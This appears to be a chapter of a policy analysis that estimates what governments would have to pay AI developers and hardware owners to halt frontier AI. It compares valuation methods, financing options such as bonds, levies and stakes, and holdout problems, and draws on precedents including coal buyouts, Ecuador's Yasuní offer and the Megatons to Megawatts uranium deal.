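Diablo Canyon shows that keeping a closure reversible takes money as well as restraint. Its retention program came to about $235,000 for each of the 1,500 employees over seven years. The payments were meant to keep the plant safe until it closed, but they also helped keep a trained workforce in place until the state decided to keep the plant open. Without that decision, the staff would have gradually left and PG&E would not have ordered new fuel.

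During an AI pause, a government could pay owners to maintain their chips in sealed, monitored buildings. It could keep model weights in encrypted storage that opened only if several parties supplied their keys, although this would not reveal whether a company had kept another copy. It might also pay researchers to work on safety, both because the work is valuable and to stop them from taking their knowledge to a country without a pause. All of these measures would make a planned restart easier, and some would also help a company or government that wanted to break the agreement early.

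The payment should differ too. For a permanent closure the government buys the asset, while for a pause it pays something closer to rent, plus the value the asset loses while idle. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, a two-year pause costs their owners 44% of the chips' initial value, and a five-year pause costs 76%. A government that plans a short pause but keeps renewing it could pay most of the purchase price while the owners keep the chips and the right to switch them back on.

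## What it would cost to buy out frontier AI

Escrow and staged payments only help if the government can raise the money. The fifth premise of the argument for a buyout is that someone can afford it. For frontier AI, that depends mostly on how one defines the owners' loss, and the possible definitions give very different sums. Anthropic is a good test case because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

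### Four measures of one company's loss

The first measure is market value, the price investors put on the whole company. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which valued it at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times, 2026, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $97, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports a closing value of $1.3 trillion.

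Those figures are inconsistent, because a company worth $1.5 trillion at $83 a share should be worth about $1.75 trillion at $97. The reports probably use different share counts, since staff and investors often have rights to shares that a company has not yet issued. A law that promised owners "market value" without defining it could lead to a dispute over $450 billion for this company alone.

The second measure is money spent, less depreciation. Before the share sale, investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic, which still held $112.4 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. The company had therefore used up between $19 billion and $29 billion of its investors' money, at most about 2% of its market value.

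Repaying that sum would satisfy few shareholders. Even if Anthropic also paid out all its cash, including the proceeds of the share sale, shareholders would receive about $14 a share. Early investors might still make a profit, but anyone who bought on the first day of trading would lose more than 80%.

The third measure is debt, and Anthropic's important debts are its contracts for computing power. Tully counts seven of them, worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, so it owes that money even if it doesn't use the computers. The Korea Times puts the company's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, perhaps because its figure includes newer or looser agreements.

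The fourth measure is forgone profits. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the loss has little to do with running the business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of financing instruments, mainly notes convertible into shares, which rose in value with the company. That leaves a loss of $8.3 billion. Tully also excludes staff pay in shares and some other non-cash costs, and calculates an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

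| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Market value | $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion |
| Investors' money used up | $19 billion to $29 billion |
| Computing contracts it cannot cancel | $441 billion |
| Profit at the first-half rate, most favorable version | $3.2 billion a year |

Anthropic's value depends largely on expected growth. Its revenue was 14 times higher than a year earlier, and at a constant $3.2 billion a year it would need 400 years to earn $1.3 trillion. A government that offered to pay forgone profits would have to forecast that growth, and Germany's experience with lignite suggests that such forecasts can be badly wrong even for a mature industry.

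### Why the share price includes the thing being banned

A company valued at $1.3 trillion with steady profits must earn $130 billion a year to give investors a 10% annual return. That is 40 times what Anthropic earns now. Most of the difference has to come from models that do not exist yet, so the share price depends largely on technology that a training halt would forbid. A government that paid the full price would be compensating owners for expected profits from products it had judged too dangerous to build.

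The owners can reply that other people would have paid for their hopes of future profit the day before a training halt, and a court that asks what a willing buyer would have offered may well count those hopes. The companies' existing products would lose less value in a halt than the share price implies, because the companies would stop spending on training and no rival could release a better model and take their customers.

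A credible threat of a shutdown would lower the price of a buyout before any shutdown took place. On 5 November 2026, after Democrats won the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% and the companies in it lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) links the fall to fears of limits on building data centers. Scripps News' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes a sell-off centered on companies tied to data center construction. Higher interest rates were hurting the same companies, so the election does not explain the whole fall. Still, investors were reacting to the prospect of slower construction, and the prospect of a ban would presumably lower share prices more.

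Whether prices fall also depends on what the government has promised to pay. Suppose a company is worth 100 if it survives, and investors see a 40% chance of a shutdown:

share price = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × compensation

With no compensation, the price drops to 60. If the government promises to pay the share price just before the shutdown, the price depends on compensation that is itself set by the price, and the only consistent value is 100. The promise keeps the price from falling, and taxpayers then pay 100 for shares that investors would otherwise have sold for 60. A promise of half the market price gives a price of 75 and a payment of 37.5. A law could avoid this circularity by paying a fixed sum or basing compensation on costs.

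### Counting each loss once

Adding up the market values of every AI company, cloud company and chip maker would count much of the loss twice. According to The Korea Times, the investors who bought Anthropic shares privately alongside the public sale included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Google's share price already reflects its stake in Anthropic. The $441 billion of computing contracts also appears twice, as a cost to Anthropic and as expected income for the companies renting it the computers.

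Counting debt separately could also make the government pay twice. If it pays a cloud company for a data center, the company can repay the bank that financed it, so the government should not pay the bank too. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, have total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and measures obligations rather than losses. Because of this, and because most of these companies have other businesses from which to pay, the $4 trillion should not be added to the price of a buyout.

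The estimate below has only two parts, the developers and the hardware.

The low case repays developers the money they have used up, allowing $0.1 trillion for all of them, several times Anthropic's share. The high case pays them market value. That is $2 trillion for Anthropic, less roughly $0.2 trillion of cash that its owners would keep, and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, the valuation at which it reportedly raised $11 billion in November (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The OpenAI figure is a weaker guide than a public share price because the new investors bought less than 1% of the company. Adding half as much again to the two companies' total, for xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google, Meta and other large companies, gives $4.6 trillion. The added half is a guess because those laboratories have no share price of their own.

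The hardware estimate starts from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), which cites industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Of that $5 trillion, companies would spend about $0.6 trillion in the first year if spending grows by 25% a year, or $1 trillion if it stays flat. The low case assumes that companies worldwide spent $0.6 trillion in 2026, $0.4 trillion in 2025 and $0.2 trillion in 2024. The high case assumes $1 trillion, $0.5 trillion and $0.25 trillion for the same years.

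Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and this year's purchases count in full, it is now worth $0.8 trillion in the low case and $1.2 trillion in the high case. Buildings add about $0.4 trillion to the high case. The low case excludes them because owners could use them for ordinary computing.

How much the owners lose on each part depends on the scope of the withdrawal. For a training halt, the low case covers half of the money the developers have used up and nothing for hardware, since the chips can still run existing models. The high case covers three-quarters of the developers' market value, plus a quarter of the equipment's value because a glut would make each chip worth less. In a service shutdown, the developers lose all their value, and the equipment loses half of its value in the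 low case and three-quarters in the high case. In a hardware shutdown, both the developers and the equipment lose all their value.

| Trillions of dollars | Training halt | Service shutdown | Hardware shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, low | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hardware, low | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total, low | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Developers, high | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Hardware, high | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
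| Total, high | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The fractions are judgments, and changing them moves the totals by hundreds of billions. The choice between costs and market value matters far more than any of the fractions. For a training halt, it changes the total by a factor of more than 70, which is wider than the spread of estimates for RWE.

The table leaves out chip makers' lost sales. If equipment makes up 80% of the $5 trillion in planned spending and its makers keep half of that as profit, they would lose about $2 trillion. A government would have good grounds to refuse to compensate them, because they would keep their factories and could make other chips, but they would certainly lobby for it.

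Payments as low as the low estimates are also unlikely to win anyone's consent. An owner who could keep a business worth $1.3 trillion will not give it up for $29 billion. British slaveholders accepted 44% of market value in cash when they could no longer stop abolition, and at that rate the developers would get $2 trillion. If hardware is valued at depreciated cost, a hardware shutdown would then cost between $2.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion. That seems a more realistic price for owners who are resigned to losing.

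### What the United States could borrow

The table compares the cost of a hardware shutdown, the most expensive case, with the US economy and budget. It assumes the United States pays for everything, including chips in other countries. Amounts are rounded.

| | Amount | Low cost, $0.9 trillion | High cost, $6.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2025 | $31 trillion | 3% | 20% |
| Federal revenue, fiscal 2025 | $5.2 trillion | 17% | 119% |
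| Federal deficit, fiscal 2025 | $1.8 trillion | Half | 3.4 times |
| Money paid out under the 2008 bank rescue | $0.44 trillion | 2 times | 14 times |
| Pandemic relief, 2020 and 2021 | $4.6 trillion | 20% | 135% |

Congress could finance a buyout at the low estimate of $0.9 trillion, since it has borrowed far more than that within months in an emergency. But it could not treat the buyout as an ordinary budget item. At 0.1% of GDP a year, the highest rate at which any country has funded its own coal exit, the payments would take 29 years.

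The high estimate, $6.2 trillion, is about a third larger than all the pandemic relief, and owners would want the money sooner than the relief was paid out. Borrowing that much at 5% interest would cost $310 billion a year, around 6% of federal revenue. That would be painful but probably bearable for a country in real danger. Legislators might still not vote for it, since most of the money would go to the shareholders of a few companies.

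The bank rescue is a misleading precedent in one respect, because the Treasury got nearly all its money back. It mostly bought shares and other assets, and the banks recovered, so the final cost was roughly $30 billion. After a permanent AI shutdown, the government would own chips that it had promised to keep switched off, so it could not expect to recoup its spending the same way.

### Bond markets and taxes during a shutdown

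The government would also be borrowing at a bad time. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), government debt is rising relative to GDP worldwide, which reduces governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. Government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. During the pandemic, by contrast, interest rates were close to zero and the Federal Reserve bought much of the new debt.

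A collapse in AI shares could spread to government bonds. The Bank of England warns that investors who lose heavily on shares may have to sell other assets, including government debt, to repay their loans. Hedge funds that have bought government bonds with borrowed money would make this worse. The US Treasury might therefore be trying to sell trillions of dollars of new bonds while investors were selling old ones.

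There are two reasons to expect less trouble than this. In most financial crises, investors have wanted more US government debt because it seems safer than the alternatives. A shutdown would also remove large borrowers that compete with the government. Hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and Morningstar reports the Bank's view that the AI boom may be pushing up interest rates around the world. That pressure would ease if companies stopped building data centers.

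If the Treasury paid owners in bonds, it would not have to find buyers first, but many owners would sell the bonds immediately, as British slaveholders did with their government stock. Bonds that owners could sell only in stages over ten years would strain the market less, but they would also be worth less to the owners, who would ask for more of them.

Tax revenue would fall just as the government had to pay for the buyout. Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, so each 1% fall in GDP costs the government around $50 billion a year. A recession that cut GDP by 3% would cost it more than $150 billion, before counting unemployment benefits. The government would also collect less tax on investment gains. If shares lost $10 trillion in value, and investors would otherwise have cashed in a twentieth of that as gains and paid 20% tax on it, the government would lose another $100 billion in the first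 year.

An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* (2026), puts AI's share of recent US economic growth at 20% to 40%, depending on the measure. Much of that growth comes from construction, which would stop even if the government compensated the owners, so the lost growth would be a cost on top of the buyout. Not all of that loss should be attributed to the shutdown, because the danger that prompted it would also hurt the economy.

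### Paying lenders only

Most of the high estimate goes to shareholders, so the government could reduce the cost by paying only the lenders. The purpose of paying them would be to keep data center failures from causing bank failures.

In a 2025 report, the Bank of England expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to finance about half of AI infrastructure spending. If half of the $1.2 trillion to $1.75 trillion already spent was borrowed, lenders are owed at most $600 billion to $900 billion. Many of the borrowers are hyperscalers that could repay their loans with profits from their other businesses. If 30% of the debt went unpaid, covering it would cost $180 billion to $260 billion.

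Working out who should receive the money would take time. EconoTimes describes arrangements in which one company finances a project, buys its services and supplies its equipment, often through a legal entity created for the purpose. Such arrangements can make it unclear who would ultimately bear a loss. A government could guarantee all these debts on the first day and investigate later, though it would then cover some lenders who had taken foolish risks.

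A guarantee for lenders would limit the damage from a shutdown and win the banks' support. It would do little to reduce the companies' resistance, because executives and shareholders decide whether to fight an order, and they would still bear their full losses.

### Tax credits

Tax credits would let owners recover their losses through lower taxes over many years. Legislators like them because they avoid a large upfront payment. But they don't lower the total cost, and they are worth little to a company with no profits to tax. Google could use them against its advertising income, but Anthropic would have almost no income after shutting down its services. Congress would have to let such companies sell their credits, probably at a discount, so part of the compensation would go to the buyers.

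The government already bears some of the loss through the tax system. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah describes the economist Dean Baker's argument that corporate tax makes the government a partner in every company. The government takes 21% of profits, and a company that loses money can deduct the loss from later profits. Deductions on hardware worth $1.6 trillion could save its owners up to $0.34 trillion in tax. Companies that have already deducted the full cost of their chips would save nothing more, and a government that also paid them the chips' remaining value could be subsidizing the same spending twice.

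### Shares in a later restart

If the withdrawal is a pause, the government can compensate each company with a tradable right to part of the industry if it restarts, such as shares in whatever company is licensed to operate the stored models.

Suppose a business would be worth 100 after a restart, and investors see a 40% chance of a restart in five years' time. At a 10% discount rate, a claim on the business is worth about 25 today, and it costs the Treasury no cash. An executive who is 90% sure that researchers will make the technology safe would value the same claim at about 56. The executives who believe most strongly in AI, and are therefore hardest to persuade with money, would value it most.

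The danger is that thousands of shareholders would then want the pause to end early, because a five-year wait reduces the value of their claim from 40 to 25. The government could increase the claim by 10% for each year of the pause. Shareholders would then gain nothing from an earlier restart, but they would still gain from a restart, so the government would still need safety officials who could withstand the lobbying. Under a permanent ban, the claims would be worthless.

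### A levy on the firms that remain

Cigarette makers financed the tobacco buyout, and the Pacific coast fishermen who kept fishing repaid most of the cost of theirs. A similar industry levy could fund an AI buyout only in a training halt, because the other two withdrawals would leave no frontier AI sales to tax.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to Tully, or about $46 billion a year. A 10% levy on that revenue would raise $46 billion over ten years. With similar payments from the other developers, that would more than cover the low estimate for a training halt. But the developers would be funding their own compensation. A levy makes more sense if some developers close entirely and the others take over their customers.

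The government could also collect the levy before any emergency and build up a fund, much as banks pay for deposit insurance. A fund of $50 billion or $100 billion would be too small to buy out the industry, but it could pay staff, keep chips in safe storage and make the first escrow payments while Congress debated the rest.

The developers could in principle set up such a fund themselves and pay any member that agreed to stop. This would be legally risky in the United States, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company can break that law by paying a rival to delay a competing product, even to settle a patent dispute. A fund through which OpenAI and Google paid Anthropic to withdraw Claude would look similar, even if its members said they were acting for safety.

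Suspicion of a safety fund would sometimes be justified, because large developers could use it to remove a cheaper competitor and then raise prices. Congress avoided this problem in the fishing and tobacco buyouts by passing laws and having public officials run the payments. For AI, a government agency should likewise collect the levy, decide who must stop and set the amounts. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense for some agreements made under government supervision, but a fund that closes competitors would be much safer from antitrust challenges with a law of its own.

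### Buying a stake in advance

If the government already owned part of the AI companies, it would have fewer outside owners to pay. Several proposals in 2026 would have given it a stake, though for other reasons.

The Sanders bill is the largest proposal. Avi-Yonah reports that its 50% stock tax is meant to create a $7 trillion fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. In June, the Washington Examiner valued a 50% stake in the seven largest AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. Part of the gap may come from how much of a company like Google counts as an AI business, since the bill would separate that part from the company's other businesses.

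If the public owned half the shares, the high estimate for buying out developers would fall from $4.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion, but the public would lose its own half too. A $7 trillion fund that paid out 5% a year would provide $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American, partly in direct payments and partly through services such as health care and housing. A shutdown would end those benefits. Because every household would lose something, determined opposition would no longer come only from a few companies.

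The fund may never receive income as dividends. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies do not typically pay them, so a fund could raise cash only by selling its shares, and would eventually have none left. He also expects voters to blame the government for harm done by companies it partly owns, which might deter politicians from taking a stake. That fear could help bring about a withdrawal, since a government that expects blame has a reason to act early.

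Other proposals are smaller or vaguer. In July, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give US public funds 5% of their shares (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). That would cut the high estimate by only $0.23 trillion. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Buying those stakes at the market price would save nothing, since the government would only be buying earlier, and probably at a higher price than after a danger had become obvious.

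Avi-Yonah prefers a "golden share", a special share that gives the government control over certain decisions without owning much of the company. The U.S. government already holds one in U.S. Steel. For an AI developer, it could let the government order a shutdown at a price fixed in advance, such as unrecovered costs. Anyone who bought stock afterwards would know about that right and pay less. Existing owners would want something in return, perhaps access to federal land and electricity for their data centers. If investors see a 2% chance each year that the government will use the right, and expect to lose $1 trillion when it does, a fair price is about $20 billion a year. That is six times Anthropic's current profit, but small compared with paying $1 trillion during an emergency.

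## Whom a buyout of AI cannot reach

The sixth premise is that the people paid are those who control the technology, which is only partly true for frontier AI. Even if Congress found the money and every American developer accepted it, Chinese developers could go on training models, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could go on running it. Many people who lost out from the shutdown would receive nothing because they owned no shares.

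### Rivals abroad

If a government pays its own developers to stop, their customers will go to foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect even a joint American and Chinese halt to last only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

Staff might follow the customers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote that draft treaty, points out that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a foreign program could gain a lot by hiring a handful of them. It also expects companies outside a halt to undercut those inside, which gives a country's own companies a reason to lobby against joining.

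The American government can order American companies to close and settle the compensation later, but it has no such power over a company in Shenzhen. A foreign company that owns a data center in the United States may have a claim to compensation under a treaty if that data center is closed, but the American government cannot make the company shut down a data center in its own country.

### Why each purchase makes the next one dearer

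Suppose three firms share an industry's profits of 90 equally, and a government wants to close all of them. It buys the first for 30. The remaining two now share the 90, so the second costs 45. The last firm then has the whole market, so it costs 90. The government pays 165 in total for an industry that was worth 90 at the start.

The government could instead make one offer that is valid only if all three firms accept. A firm that refuses would then still share the market with the other two, so each should accept anything above 30, and the total can be as low as 90. But if each firm is sure that the other two will sell regardless of what it does, it expects to have the market to itself by refusing and can ask for 90.

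| How the government buys | Three firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 165 | 264 |
| One offer, valid only if all accept | 90 | 90 |
| Each firm is sure the others will sell | 270 | 900 |

Even the figure of 165 depends on owners not looking ahead. An owner who sees what the government is doing will want to sell last, and will turn down 30 in the hope of 90. Economists call such an owner a holdout. The last firm might also be worth more than 90, because it could raise its prices once it had no competitors.

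Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, studied a similar problem, in which a company tries to buy up its rivals. In their model, it can buy the whole industry only if there are relatively few firms. A company that succeeds at least gets a monopoly, while a government that closes an industry gets no profits from it.

An offer that depends on everyone's consent works only if the government would actually drop the whole deal after one refusal. In an emergency, it would be under pressure to buy the two willing firms and keep negotiating with the third, and the owners would know this. If all three firms are in its own country, the government can avoid the problem by ordering them to close and paying each 30. If the third firm is abroad, the government can close the other two for 60 but must then bargain with an owner whose business has just tripled in value.

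### Taking money not to sell

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, looked at this kind of bargain from the seller's side. Suppose a country owns weapons it does not need, and a buyer offers 10 for them. The sale would do harm of 30 to one other country and 20 to another. The seller can then earn up to 50 by keeping the weapons and charging both countries for not selling.

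To collect the 30, the seller has to threaten to sell the weapons if the first country refuses to pay. But if the second country is still offering 20 to prevent a sale, the seller would do better to accept that than to sell for 10. The first country may therefore doubt the threat and leave the second to pay. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the seller being able to commit to such threats.

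The main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union and agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million toward dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have canceled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. One estimate put the cost of keeping a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year, so Ukraine could hardly have afforded to keep the weapons it gave up. Twenty years later Russia invaded, which may make other states less willing to trade a dangerous asset for money and assurances.

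A country outside an AI halt could similarly ask several governments to pay it for keeping a dangerous AI model off the market. But the paper analyzes a single object that only one buyer can own, whereas an AI developer could accept money for not selling and then secretly sell a copy.

The seller may also misjudge the buyers. In the paper's model, when only the buyers know how much harm they would cause, the seller has to judge them by what they are willing to pay, and sometimes sells to a buyer who will do more damage than the purchase is worth.

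### Buying coal in order to leave it in the ground

Harstad (2012) asked how a group of countries can cut fossil fuel use when others will not join, in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*. If the group burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If it mines less, the price rises and others mine more. Most estimates he cites suggest that this leakage cancels 5% to 25% of the cut.

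His solution is for the group to buy foreign deposits and leave them untouched, starting with those that are barely worth mining. Suppose coal sells for 60 a ton and a deposit costs 57 a ton to mine. Its owner earns 3 a ton, so if burning each ton does the group 20 of harm, both sides gain from a sale at any price between 3 and 20 a ton. If the group's own production cuts will push the price of coal up to 70, it also needs to buy the deposits that cost between 60 and 70 to mine. Once it owns those, it can make the cuts without anyone else opening a new mine.

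The nearest equivalent in AI would be to pay developers just behind the frontier, who would move up if the leaders left. Paying them would cost much less while the leaders are still competing with them than once the leaders have left, so a government should approach them first.

Harstad notes that buying deposits may lead owners to search for new ones to sell or invest in cheaper mining, and that a country may nationalize a deposit it has already sold. New competition is a bigger problem in AI, because a company can buy chips and start from nothing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls tenfold in a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can then match today's best model.

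Paying outsiders can also discourage countries from joining the group. In a simple version of Harstad's model with identical countries, three join if there is no market for deposits. If the group must compensate each outside country in full, only two join, because staying out pays too well. More countries may join if the group must compensate only the producers.

### Ecuador offers to leave its oil alone

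In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave more than 840 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. The offer was much like the one Harstad recommends, and Mongabay (2012) quotes him as saying that his results had strengthened his belief in such projects.

According to the United Nations Development Programme's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013), the price was half of the $7.2 billion that Ecuador expected to forgo at 2007 oil prices. UNDP held the money in trust, and Ecuador's finance ministry gave guarantee certificates to anyone who contributed more than $50,000, presumably to reassure donors that the government would not take their money and then drill.

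The fund had received only $6.5 million by the end of 2012. President Rafael Correa canceled the plan in August 2013, blaming the hypocrisy of the rest of the world. PBS NewsHour's *Ecuador Pulls Plug on Innovative Cash-for-Conservation Plan in Amazon* (2013) reported that the United States, China and Japan had given nothing.

The same report said the plan had raised $336 million. Ecuador Times' *Yasuní initiative will be officially reverted* (2013) puts the total at about $300 million but says only about $13 million had arrived. UNDP's figures from August 2012 help explain the gap. Of the $117 million that Ecuador's negotiators then said they had mobilized, $5.45 million was in the fund. The rest was commitments and technical cooperation that would never pass through it.

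Price does not seem to have been the problem with Ecuador's offer. Ecuador said that leaving the oil in the ground would avoid 407 million tons of carbon dioxide, so it was asking for about $9 a ton. The coal compensation that Nacke and colleagues studied averaged $37.50 a ton. The true cost of Ecuador's offer would have been higher than $9 a ton, because other countries would have pumped some of the oil that Ecuador did not, but the offer was cheap even if they replaced a substantial share of it.

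Free-riding is a better explanation. Every country would benefit if the oil stayed in the ground, whether or not it had paid, so each did best if the others paid. Ecuador's threat to drill was believable, but it did not depend on what any single donor did. In the scheme that Jehiel and colleagues describe, by contrast, a donor's refusal would trigger the outcome that donor feared most.

The economist Joan Martinez-Alier gave another explanation in REDD-Monitor (2013), saying that Correa had been undermining the plan from within since 2009. Both explanations may be right, because a donor who doubts the seller has one more reason to let others pay.

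In 2023, 58.95% of Ecuadorian voters voted to stop oil drilling in the ITT block of Yasuní National Park. The government closed the first of the block's 247 wells a year later (Morales, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*, 2024). But in September 2026 a blown fuse shut down 161 wells there, so most of the 247 must still have been working (Silva, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*, 2026). The Waorani, an Indigenous people whose territory overlaps the park, have protested the delay (Amazon Watch, *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows*, 2026).

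### America buys Russia's weapons uranium

The United States had more success with Russian uranium. In February 1993, the two governments agreed that Russia would convert 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from its warheads into ordinary reactor fuel over 20 years (EIA's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013)). NNSA, the US agency that monitored the work, says this is equivalent to about 20,000 weapons. Russia delivered the last shipment in December 2013.

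*Russia, US Complete Warheads-for-Fuel Program*, on Johnson's Russia List, puts Russia's earnings at $17 billion. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by Centrus Energy, the successor to the company that handled the American side, describes an $8 billion program that cost taxpayers nothing. The lower figure may cover only part of what Russia sold. Even the higher figure comes to only $850,000 per warhead.

The deal avoided most of the problems that defeated Ecuador's. It had one seller and one buyer, and the buyer could resell what it bought as fuel, which for years supplied nearly 10% of American electricity. Russia had more weapons uranium than it needed and was short of money. According to The Moscow Times (2013), the sales brought cash and jobs to the Russian nuclear industry after the Soviet collapse, when people worried about what impoverished scientists might do.

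The purchase removed a stockpile but left Russia able to make more. Russia kept thousands of warheads and its enrichment plants, and it has since sold the United States fuel from its commercial enrichment business (World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*).

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium, and inspectors can count them. A government that bought them from foreign owners could recover some of the cost by using them for approved work in a monitored data center. But Russia was selling surplus uranium, whereas frontier developers want all the chips they can get.

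### Open-weight models

Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied. The weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a portable hard drive. If a developer has shared a dangerous model with only a few people, the authorities may be able to stop it from spreading, though they could not be sure that no other copies existed. Barnett thinks that once thousands of people have downloaded the model and it can run on a small cluster, stopping them may be impossible.

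Paying people to delete their copies would not work either. If a government offered $1,000 per copy, one person could make a hundred copies, delete them all in front of an official and keep another at home.

Money can still buy a developer's promise not to release its next model. The price might be modest, because a company that gives its weights away earns little from them directly. It would be higher if the company released models to weaken its competitors or attract customers for its other services.

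### People who own no shares

A buyout at market value pays whoever owns the company when it happens. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that they receive only if they stay for several years. An employee due $2 million in shares next year has no claim as an owner if the company closes this year. Her contract sets the number of shares, but nobody can prove she would have stayed long enough to receive them.

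Employees are also the people most able to restart the work elsewhere. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants them to have funded jobs in safer research and to face arrest if they do prohibited work abroad. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, less than 1% of the lowest cost estimate for a hardware shutdown.

The losses of companies that depend on AI are much harder to check. A software company that built its product on a developer's model could lose its whole business if the service shut down. A competitor that was already losing customers could also blame its losses on the shutdown. The government could use invoices to refund what each company had spent on AI services in the previous year, but a company that had spent $20,000 might have lost $2 million. Suppliers' claims for orders that nobody had yet placed are also hard to check.

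Most of what users would lose has no documented price. Barnett expects people to become attached to AI assistants and companions, and governments to face popular opposition if they restrict AI. If 100 million people each wanted $200 to do without an assistant, the total would be $20 billion, which a government could afford. But it could not tell who really wanted $200 and who wanted $2,000, so it would probably have to pay everyone the same. Some users would not regard money as a substitute. They would resemble the people in coal regions who wanted to protect their identity as well as their income.

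### Developers who want something other than money

A founder with $20 billion gains little from another $10 billion. A higher price may make no difference to a founder who wants power or wants to be remembered for building the technology. Barnett argues that the people who run AI companies expect enormous personal rewards from continuing, even if the work is risky for everyone else.

Their motives differ, though, and some may want less money than the share price suggests. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him. That could be an excuse, but a developer who sincerely believes this would refuse even a large sum to stop alone, and might accept very little if everyone else stopped too. This is another reason to make an offer that binds all developers at once.

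A buyout of AI would not persuade someone who wants to be first, or a government that wants AI for military advantage. Ukraine gave up missiles it could not afford, Russia sold surplus uranium, and the deposits that would be cheapest to buy under Harstad's proposal are barely worth mining. By contrast, a frontier developer would be selling what it values most. A government can overrule a founder in its own country who refuses to sell, but it has no such power over a foreign government.

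### Controlling the chips instead

A halt may not need every developer's consent if a few countries control the hardware all developers need. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips require. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies acted together, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

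The coalition would refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, and the chips those countries already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. It would also ban imports of their AI services, which would make it harder for them to undercut the coalition's companies. Countries that joined could use the coalition's data centers for approved work.

This replaces many possible holdouts with a few. The Netherlands could ask a high price for its cooperation, because no other country has a company that makes machines like ASML's. But bargaining with a few governments that already work closely with Washington or Beijing is far easier than buying out every developer in the world.

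The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different proposal in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centers that both countries could inspect. Companies would keep training and selling models, but only up to a limit that the two governments would raise together. Other countries would receive data centers, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

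Companies would need much less compensation under this plan than in a shutdown, although a limit on what they could build would still lower their share prices. The plan would also pay every citizen, including those who own no shares, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. But the money would come from rapid growth produced by AI, so it could not fund a shutdown.

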